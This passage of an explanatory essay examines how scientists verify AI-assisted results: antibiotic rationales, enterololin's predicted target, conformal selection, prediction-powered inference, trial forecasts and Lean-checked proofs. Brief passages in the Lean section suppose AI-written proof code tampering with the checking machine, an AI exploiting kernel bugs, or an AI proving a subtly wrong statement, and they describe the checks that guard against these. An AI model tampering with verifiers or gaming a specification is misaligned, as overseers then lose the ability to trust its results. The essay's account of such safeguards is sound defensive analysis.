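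They then asked which part of a molecule was responsible for its score. A search program repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and had the network score what was left. If a small fragment still got a high score, they called it the "rationale" for the prediction. They computed rationales for 380 compounds, tested compounds from this group in the laboratory, and focused on one fragment that two promising molecules shared. Both molecules worked against drug-resistant strains, and one reduced infections in mice.

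The researchers could use the fragment, unlike a list of scores, to make a guess about a whole class of molecules. If the fragment is what matters, other molecules containing it should tend to work too, and chemists can make some and test them. (The mathematicians in the knot theory case used their network in much the same way.) But a "rationale" in this sense is much less than a design rationale. It identifies the part of the molecule that the network responds to, but not what that part does to a bacterium. Wong and Collins say that their models do not take mechanism into account at all. Separate studies of the two compounds showed that they disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

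Some tools try to translate a language model's internal activity into words. They don't rely on what the model writes, so they can help check whether its chain of thought is faithful, but they don't settle the question. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) introduces a detector that tracks how strongly words relevant to the reasoning appear in each layer of the network as the model generates text. It beat every other detector in the comparison on two sets of test cases. The paper still advises treating the detector's output as a diagnostic aid, not as the true explanation of what the model did.

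*Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools improved explanations of a model's behaviour, and found no improvement over explanations based on the transcript alone. The result was the same in a repeat of the test on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning switched on. The test covered particular tools and one kind of explanation, so it doesn't rule out better tools. But an explanation shouldn't be trusted more just because it draws on the network's internals.

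### A predicted mechanism and its tests: enterololin

A model's explanation can also be useful when nobody knows how the model arrived at it. In 2023 Jonathan Stokes, who had led the search that found halicin, began looking for an antibiotic that would kill harmful gut bacteria and spare the rest. According to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026), Stokes's team at McMaster University tested about 10,000 compounds against a strain of *E. coli* that can cause severe gut infections. Filtering for features such as novelty left one molecule, enterololin. The researchers had found it through laboratory testing, but they did not know how it worked.

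They used DiffDock, an AI model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that predicts how a small molecule fits against a protein. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* explains that DiffDock refines its predictions step by step until it reaches the most likely fit. The model predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that the bacterium needs to move lipoproteins (proteins with a fatty anchor) from its inner membrane towards its outer one. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most probable site was on LolE, one of these proteins, where the lipoproteins bind.

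Dillon (2025) reports in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* that the prediction took 100 seconds. Stokes treated the prediction as a guess that still needed the usual laboratory work.

The researchers first grew *E. coli* that could resist enterololin and traced the resistance to changes in the genes for LolC or LolE. If the drug killed bacteria by attacking something unrelated, such as the machinery that copies DNA, changes to these two proteins would be unlikely to protect the bacteria. Between one in 100 million and one in 10 million cells were resistant mutants, which is similar to the rate for other antibiotics that target a single protein. This is evidence against enterololin simply damaging membranes or hitting many proteins at once, because one mutation would rarely protect a bacterium from either.

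Mutations alone leave some doubt, since a change in one protein can help a cell survive damage elsewhere. The team therefore used RNA sequencing to see which genes the bacteria switched on or off in response to the drug. The pattern pointed to a problem with lipoprotein transport, the predicted pathway, but couldn't identify the protein. Gartrell and colleagues note that lolamicin, another drug that targets LolCDE, affects bacteria much as globomycin does, though globomycin blocks a different protein earlier in the same pathway.

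In the third experiment, the researchers used CRISPR, a method for acting on chosen genes, to make the bacteria produce less of the suspected target protein, instead of relying on the drug to interfere with it. They again found disrupted lipoprotein transport, which makes it less likely that the RNA pattern was a side effect of some other action of the drug.

Together, the three experiments provide strong evidence that LolCDE is the target, but weaker evidence for the exact binding site. Mutations appeared in LolC as well as LolE, and a mutation can change how a drug binds without being at the binding site. *Liganded LolCDE structures reveal a common substrate-LolE interaction guiding bacterial lipoprotein transport* (Szewczyk, Greene and colleagues, 2026) later showed that several quite different lipoproteins all attach to the same cleft on LolE. A drug bound there could plausibly block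 them, but the structures show lipoproteins in the cleft, not enterololin.

The claim about enterololin's mechanism needed its own evidence, just as the claim that the molecule kills bacteria did. Once the mechanism had passed these tests, scientists could use it as they would have used a readable rationale, for example to work out where a result should apply. Stokes's team described enterololin as specific to the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Gartrell and colleagues point out that, with a helper compound, it also has moderate activity against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to another family but makes the same protein complex. They conclude that the drug's range probably depends on how similar a bacterium's target is, although they can't yet explain all the differences in potency.

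The mechanism also helps explain why enterololin is not very potent against ordinary *E. coli*. The dose needed fell 1,024-fold in a strain with a leaky outer membrane and poor pumps for expelling drugs. The helper compound, SPR741, disrupts the outer membrane and made enterololin about as potent in bacteria without those defects as it was in that strain. So the drug seems to act strongly on its target but has difficulty reaching it. Because the target is accessible from the space between the two membranes, the drug only has to cross the outer one, so chemists can work on getting it through that membrane.

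Stokes estimates that a full study of a drug's mechanism can take up to two years and cost around $2 million. This one took six months and cost $60,000 because the researchers knew which experiments to do first. The average saving would be smaller if DiffDock often predicted the wrong protein, and one success is little evidence of how often that happens. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't establish that the drug helps anyone. The researchers tested that separately in mice, which recovered faster on enterololin than on vancomycin, a common antibiotic. According to Nature, as of 2026 no antibiotic developed with AI has become a drug that helps patients.

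### Insisting on readable models

Some people would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can understand. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because accountability would suffer. A readable model appeals to scientists because it needs no separate account of its reasons, which could be unfaithful. Anyone who could read the husky classifier would have noticed that it relied on snow before they used it. Something similar is possible for language models on certain problems. Young describes a method in which the model translates a question into a computer program and the program works out the answer, so the written steps are the ones that produced it.

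But as Young notes, the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that cannot be put into symbols. Chemistry has a similar problem. Older models for predicting a molecule's activity used features that chemists had chosen by hand, so their inputs were easier to understand. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* reports that such approaches often fail on molecules with new structures, which doctors most need as bacteria become resistant. A rule that allowed only readable models might well have kept researchers from finding halicin. A readable model can also be wrong about bacteria, so its candidates would need the same laboratory tests.

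Giving up some accuracy for a readable model makes sense mainly where people will act on the model's output without testing it. Where a readable model does about as well as an opaque one, there is no good reason to choose the opaque one.

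## Statistical tests that hold for any model

Researchers can measure how often a network is right without knowing how it works. They check its predictions on held-out molecules, which neither the network nor its developers have seen. If the network gets 320 of 400 right, its accuracy on molecules of that kind is 80 percent, give or take about 4 points. That margin depends only on the number of molecules and the number of correct answers. Statisticians have extended this idea to harder questions, such as which candidates to test next or whether a drug works.

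### Using held-out data once

The calculation assumes that nobody used the 400 molecules to build or choose the network. If developers try a thousand networks on them and report the best score, the 4 points mean very little. One safeguard is preregistration, which *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes as defining the entire protocol for collecting and analysing data ahead of time. Most analysts instead look at a result and then decide what to try next. The paper cites the data-analysis competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants often score clearly better on a test set they have used repeatedly than on one they have used only once.

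Reusing held-out data can greatly inflate a classifier's measured accuracy, even when the analyst seems careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes. The labels were coin flips, so no method could truly predict them more than 50 percent of the time. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in one half of the data, then dropped any whose correlation in the held-out half was weak or had the opposite sign. The analyst combined 500 of the remaining attributes into a classifier, which appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate when tested on the same held-out half.

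An attribute was kept only if its correlation exceeded one standard deviation in the first half of the data and again, in the same direction, in the held-out half. A useless attribute passes the first test about 32 percent of the time and then the second about 16 percent of the time, so roughly 500 of the 10,000 pass both by chance. Each of these happens to correlate weakly with the right answers in that held-out set, and the 500 weak correlations add up. Cross-validation, in which analysts hold out different parts of the data in turn, doesn't help, because they still use the same data to choose the attributes and to score the result.

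Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program computes it on both halves of the data. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns only the one from the first half. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about the held-out data that it is hard to fit anything to them, even by accident. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63 percent. When 20 of the attributes did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

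AI agents that analyse data have the same freedom to try one thing after another. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) tested agents that check scientific hypotheses against data, and most of those without a strict statistical procedure did not consistently stay within the permitted false-positive rate. The paper's own system, POPPER, stayed below the limit on every dataset, but its false-positive rate was high when it ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. This is presumably because a procedure for combining tests can't correct for tests that a weak model has designed badly.

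### Choosing which candidates to test

Suppose a company has thousands of untested molecules and wants a shortlist in which no more than 10 percent are inactive. A network has scored them all, but nobody can tell from a score of 0.9 how likely a molecule is to work. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced a method, now usually called conformal selection, that works with scores from any model. It requires a set of already tested molecules that were not in the network's training data.

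1. The network scores the tested molecules and the new candidates.
2. For each candidate, the company counts the tested molecules that scored at least as high and were nevertheless inactive. It adds one to this count and divides by the number of tested molecules plus one. The result is the candidate's p-value. Leaving aside a detail about ties, with *n* tested molecules it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of inactive tested molecules scoring at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

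3. The company ranks the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for handling many tests at once. With *m* candidates and a permitted share *q* of false ones, the limit for the candidate in place *r* is *qr/m*. The company finds the last candidate in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and chooses that one and all those above it.

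Here is an example with 99 tested molecules, five candidates and a permitted share of 10 percent:

| Candidate | Inactive tested molecules scoring as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| C | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D | 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| E | 39 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The last candidate within its limit is C, so the company tests A, B and C, even though B misses its own limit. C's p-value is a cautious estimate that 6 percent of molecules are inactive and still score as high as C. Among five candidates, the company should expect 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 such molecules, which is 10 percent of a shortlist of three. Adding D would raise the expected number to 0.55 in a shortlist of four, or about 14 percent.

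This procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false candidates in the shortlist. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that this is an average over the randomness in the data, so an individual shortlist can have a much higher share. The paper therefore develops bounds on the actual share of false candidates in a shortlist.

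A more obvious approach, selecting candidates with ordinary conformal prediction, works badly. Jin and Candès tried it on a public dataset of about 41,000 molecules tested against HIV, of which only 3 percent were active, and set aside about 8,000 as candidates. The method guaranteed that its statements about molecules would be right 90 percent of the time on average, but when they chose every molecule it confidently labelled active, about 80 percent of their choices were wrong. The guarantee allows about 800 errors among the 8,000 candidates, only about 250 of which were active, so most of the choices could be wrong without violating it. Even with a guarantee of 99 percent, more than 35 percent of the choices were wrong.

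When conformal selection was allowed a 10 percent share of wrong choices, 9.6 percent of its choices were wrong on average. But it chose only about 26 molecules and found 8 percent of the active ones. When the allowed share was 50 percent, it chose 240 and found 41 percent. The method limits the share of wrong choices but not the number of good molecules it misses, which depends on the network. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery* that the method also found more of the desirable molecules than an earlier method on 15 datasets from the drug company Merck.

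An easy way to misuse the procedure is to trim the list of candidates beforehand. If A to E had been the top five of 500, the company should have expected 500 × 0.06 = 30 inactive molecules with scores as high as C's, and the shortlist of three would be of little use. *Calibrated Weighted Rank Aggregation for Virtual Screening*, a 2026 search for molecules that bind to the vitamin D receptor, took the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates, then applied Benjamini–Hochberg within that group at 5 percent. The 5 percent limit is guaranteed only if the comparison molecules went through the same cut. The paper uses the p-values more modestly, as notes for experts who review the shortlist.

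### When the new candidates are different

Conformal selection relies on exchangeability, which means that the data would be equally likely if the tested molecules and the new ones were swapped. This is true if both come at random from the same library. But chemists often want a molecule unlike anything they have tested, and in that case the assumption may not hold.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, trained a model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat and used it to pick the most fat-soluble ones from chemical families it had never seen. When the comparison molecules came from familiar families, limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent on the share of wrong picks produced actual shares of about 30, 30 and 36 percent. The model was more accurate on familiar families, so few of their poor molecules had high scores,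 which made the p-values for the new molecules too small.

Comparison molecules from unfamiliar families brought the shares down to about 14, 17 and 30 percent, consistent with the limits given only 18 runs. But this required measurements on 428 such molecules, and with a limit of 10 percent the procedure selected nothing in two thirds of the runs. The shortlists were also no better than the same number of molecules taken from the top of the model's own ranking, but the method gives a company a principled way to decide how far down that ranking to go.

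In the same experiments, discarding the fifth of candidates about which the model was least certain did not solve the problem, and slightly reduced the share of good choices, from 61.5 to 59.1 percent. The model's uncertainty mostly reflected how much the measurements varied among similar training molecules, and had little to do with whether a molecule was new.

The guarantee can also fail if inactive molecules are more common among the candidates than among the tested molecules, as happens when a company's archive contains mostly its successes. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) calculates that if 20 percent of the tested molecules and 80 percent of the candidates are inactive, the actual share can reach almost 40 percent when the permitted share is 10 percent. The p-value divides by the number of all tested molecules, so having few inactive ones in the archive makes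 every candidate look better than it is. In large samples, the worst case is the permitted share multiplied by the ratio of the two proportions, here 0.1 × 0.8/0.2, or 40 percent.

A company can correct for this by comparing candidates only with the inactive molecules in its archive, provided that inactive molecules have similar scores in the archive and among the new candidates. This requires many inactive molecules. With 80, the smallest possible p-value is 1/81, so with 1,000 candidates and a limit of 10 percent, the procedure has to choose either at least 124 molecules or none. Choi also considers testing a random sample of the new candidates first and comparing the rest with those. This costs money, but it makes the tested molecules representative of the new candidates regardless of what is in the archive.

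### Estimating an average from predictions

Some scientific claims are about a whole population, such as "30 percent of the molecules in this library are toxic to human cells." If the library holds 10,000 molecules and the laboratory can afford to test 100, it can test 100 at random and ignore the network, or it can let the network label everything and count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. They average the network's predictions over the molecules that nobody has tested, measure on the tested ones how far the predictions are too high on average, and subtract that error:

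$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr).$$

Here *f* is the network, the *N* molecules with a tilde are untested, and the *n* others have laboratory results *Y*. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95 percent of repetitions, is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

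where the first variance is that of the network's errors and the second that of its predictions.

Suppose 30 of the 100 tested molecules are toxic, and another 10,000 are untested. A good network labels 34 percent of the untested molecules toxic. It wrongly labels 5 of the tested molecules toxic and misses 1 that is, so its figure is 4 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 30 percent. A useless network labels 60 percent of molecules toxic at random. It wrongly labels 42 of the tested molecules toxic and misses 12 that are, so its figure is 30 points too high, and the corrected estimate is again 30 percent.

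| | Predictions alone | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good network | 34% ± 0.9 | 30% ± 4.8 |
| Useless network | 60% ± 1.0 | 30% ± 13.2 |
| No network | – | 30% ± 9.0 |

The predictions alone give very narrow intervals around the wrong answers. In a real sample, the corrected estimates would not be exactly equal, but they would be right on average. Without the good network, the laboratory would need roughly 350 tests to get an interval of 4.8 points, so the network saves it about 250 tests. The useless network makes the interval wider than ignoring it would, because its errors vary more than the results themselves do. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions, with the weight estimated from the data. For a useless network, the weight falls to about zero and the interval returns to about 9 points.

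Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the original method to AlphaFold's predictions, which biologists had used to study whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions with no fixed shape. Treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that was far too narrow and substantially overestimated the association. With the correction, 316 laboratory labels were enough to establish that the association exists, compared with 799 without predictions. The saving was smaller in a study of gene activity, which needed 764 labels with predictions and 900 without.

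The method relies on random labelling, so the laboratory must choose at random which molecules to test. If chemists test the molecules that are easiest to make, the network's errors on those may be a poor guide to its errors on the rest. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the chance of having a label depends on the missing result itself, every method they consider gives biased answers, including the one that uses no predictions. They also describe newer uses of the method, such as evaluating language models with a few human ratings and many ratings by another model.

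The correction also depends on the network having been trained on other data. If the useless network had memorised the 100 laboratory results, it would make no errors on the tested molecules, so there would be nothing to subtract, and the "corrected" estimate would be 60 percent, give or take 1. Networks rarely memorise data this completely, but when Song and colleagues used the same houses to train a model of house prices and to correct its errors, the resulting intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

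Even when everything goes well, the estimate is for the library as a whole. It doesn't identify which molecules are toxic, so a chemist with one molecule still has to test it.

### Forecasts in randomised trials

In a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, some patients decline quickly and others slowly whatever treatment they get, and this variation makes the drug's effect hard to see. Prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, uses a model's forecasts to remove some of it. Researchers train the model on patients from earlier studies who did not receive the new drug. They then lock it, and use what they know about each patient at the start of the trial to forecast how that patient would do on placebo. Companies often call such a forecast a "digital twin". When the trial is over, the researchers fit the equation

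$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 S_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where *Y* is the patient's outcome, *T* is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, *S* is the forecast and ε is the variation that remains. The estimate of β₁ is the drug's effect.

According to *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023), the variance of that estimate falls in proportion to the squared correlation between forecast and outcome. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance falls by 25 percent, so a trial that needed 400 patients could enroll about 300 instead. If the correlation is 0.3, the variance falls by only 9 percent.

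A bad forecast does no harm beyond the lost saving, because chance decides who gets the drug. Suppose the model forecasts two points more decline than patients on placebo really have. The forecasts for both groups are off by the same two points, so the difference between the groups doesn't change. If the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, the estimate of β₂ comes out near zero and the analysis is almost the same as without them. But if the researchers had dropped the placebo group to save money and compared treated patients with their forecasts, the error would have biased the result by two points, and a drug that does nothing would have appeared to slow the disease.

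The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, accepted the method in September 2022. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) calls it an acceptable approach for the primary analysis of a trial, and states that control of false positives does not depend on the choice or performance of the prognostic model. The opinion covers trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a cognitive test, that are large enough for the statistical theory to apply. It also sets conditions:

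- The historical data must be independent of the trial.
- Developers should check the correlation between forecast and outcome on data that they did not use for training, and the method's handbook describes how to lower the figure further when planning a trial, in case it is still too optimistic.
- A company should justify why it expects to gain more than from ordinary adjustment for a few measurements such as a patient's starting score.
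- A smaller trial must still be large enough for its other purposes.

The EMA did not approve any procedure for building the model, partly because nobody can foresee whether a model will predict well in every disease. It also notes that historical data may stop being useful when the available treatments change. Regulators can be this relaxed about the model's inner workings because an error in the model mostly wastes the company's money. The main danger is that a company expects too much from the forecasts, recruits too few patients, and misses a real effect.

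The benefits so far are moderate. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) ranks this as the most mature use of digital twins. It cites a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which the forecasts reduced the unexplained variation in selected cognitive outcomes by about 9 to 15 percent. Few companies seem to use such methods. According to notes from the statisticians' federation EFSPI (2026), European regulators said at a meeting in May 2026 that they had seen only a few submissions that combine several measurements into one prognostic score, and similarly few that use machine learning.

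### Measuring the wrong outcome

All these guarantees apply only to the measured outcome. Jin and Candès also tested conformal selection on records of 215 job applicants, and treated a job offer as a "perfect proxy" for being qualified. If recruiters had turned down good applicants, the method would have learned to do the same, and its measured false discovery rate would still have seemed acceptable. A trial that measures a cognitive score has the same limitation if the score improves and patients' daily lives do not.

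In drug discovery, the outcome a model is tested against is sometimes another computer prediction. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, published in 2025, searched libraries of billions of molecules for ones that might bind to particular proteins. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, but running one on billions of molecules takes too long. The researchers therefore ran docking on a million molecules, trained a model to predict which others would score well, and used conformal prediction to control the model's error rate. That error rate describes how well the model predicts docking scores, which can be wrong about what binds. To check whether one of the molecules bound to its two target proteins, the researchers measured its binding to each in three independent experiments.

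## Machine-checked proofs

Some of the claims that pass a statistical test will be false, however good the test is. Mathematicians can do better when they have a complete proof of a claim, because a computer can check every step, wherever the proof came from.

### How a proof assistant works

Software that checks proofs in this way is called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

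To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first writes the claim in Lean's formal language, which requires a definition of "even". A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*. The proof is that if *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, then *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), so *r* + *s* is the *k* that the definition requires. Most people would accept this at a glance, but in Lean every rearrangement must follow from a rule about addition that somebody has already proved. Automated tools fill in most of these small steps.

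Software tools fill in the steps of the proof to produce a very detailed record, which a small program called the kernel then checks. The kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the definitions, earlier theorems and rules of logic. As long as the kernel works, bugs in the tools or in the AI that had the idea cannot make it accept an invalid proof.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A user can list the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and to treat related objects as equal (as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4). A proof can add other axioms, but Jason Rute (2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum that each one makes it "twice as hard to trust". If the author skipped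 a step and left Lean's placeholder, "sorry", the list includes that too.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into a form that a computer can check. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had written in 11 days.

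### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that the argument is "incredibly long at the moment". He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

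The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems.) The certification relied on several checks, each of which rules out a different problem:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts |
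| List the axioms | Unproved assumptions and skipped steps |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of something that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis |
| Run the whole proof through the kernel again | Steps that avoided the kernel during compilation |
| Run it through independently written checkers | A bug in one particular kernel |

Lean files can run commands while they compile, so AI-written code could in theory tamper with the machine that is checking it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. The checkers then worked on that export, which cannot run commands.

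Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file on a second pass. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on.

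On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems, again produced with Claude, in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's team compiled this version too, compared its statements with the originals and ran it through six kernels, all of which accepted it.

### What the statement says

None of these programs can tell whether a theorem means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that two positive cubes never add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. Somebody might formalise it as

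$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

If Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for all natural numbers x, y, z and n with n > 2, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI asked to settle the question could therefore return a flawless machine-checked "refutation" of the theorem. Everyone would notice that something was wrong because the theorem is famous, but perhaps nobody would notice a similar mistake in the statement of a new, technical result.

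In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small Lean files to test which checks catch which tricks. Most of the files seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof with the kernel exposed another. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every kernel, and the problem was found only by reading them.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement was so short. Mathlib's version says that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. This matches the textbook statement except that it explicitly excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the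 formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. They had also used the same theory to prove a known theorem about primes, which would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof matched the official one byte for byte.

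Other theorems need far more reading. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry when he wrote, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false. But the proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the statement easier to prove.

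The theorem checked by machine is sometimes not the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the main result had been checked, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume it had.

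### Whether the kernel can be wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof skipped no steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

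A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replies that fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof. De Moura seems right to me about this case, but the reply also implies that an independent check is weaker evidence if nobody reports the checker's version.

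Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that the proof assumes the consistency of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. A second version in another programming language, con-ron, guards against such a bug. The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But both programs accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did the official kernel and several checkers by other people, and it is very hard to see how they could all have accepted the same false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not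 yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### Certainty and understanding

A machine-checked proof can be useful even when nobody understands it. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a checked proof of the hypothesis would mean that these results hold without that assumption. Similarly, a fast test for prime numbers from the 1970s is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, so a proof of the generalised hypothesis would make that guarantee unconditional.

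A readable argument, on the other hand, can be wrong. Torres reports that a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, appeared around the same time as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Still, many mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao, one of the signatories, posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that large numbers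 of true-or-false answers will disrupt this process.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians can interpret a machine's proof after it appears, as they do with one another's. They already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, so they can build on a machine's verified proof too. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers objects to treating understanding as the only right aim, since some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so.

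The weeks after Alpöge's release offer some support for Nguyen. The proof shrank more than two-hundredfold in five days, and by 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. But the guide leaves thirteen key statements without full proofs, and the shortened proof is still 76,000 lines of Lean, not an explanation. The Riemann hypothesis will also attract volunteers for years, but some theorems in a release of several hundred probably won't.

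A chemist needs an AI's reasons partly to judge whether a molecule is likely to work, but a mathematician with a checked proof already knows that the theorem is true. Without the reasons, the mathematician lacks a sense of where else the method might work. Alpöge expects this method to extend to a still more general form of the hypothesis, and other people will find it hard to pursue such extensions until they understand the ideas.

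### Claims about the physical world

A kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. When the claim is about the world, the assumptions are usually the doubtful part. Someone could write equations for how an enzyme causes scarring in the lungs, then prove in Lean that blocking 80 percent of the enzyme halves the scarring. It would then be certain that the equations imply this result, but only experiments could show whether lungs behave as the equations describe.

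The same gap exists in software, where the thing being modelled is a program. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services proves security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. It then tests the model against the code customers use. The tests can reveal a mismatch, but they cannot prove there is none. Other tools can prove things about the code itself, though that code still has to run on a physical machine.

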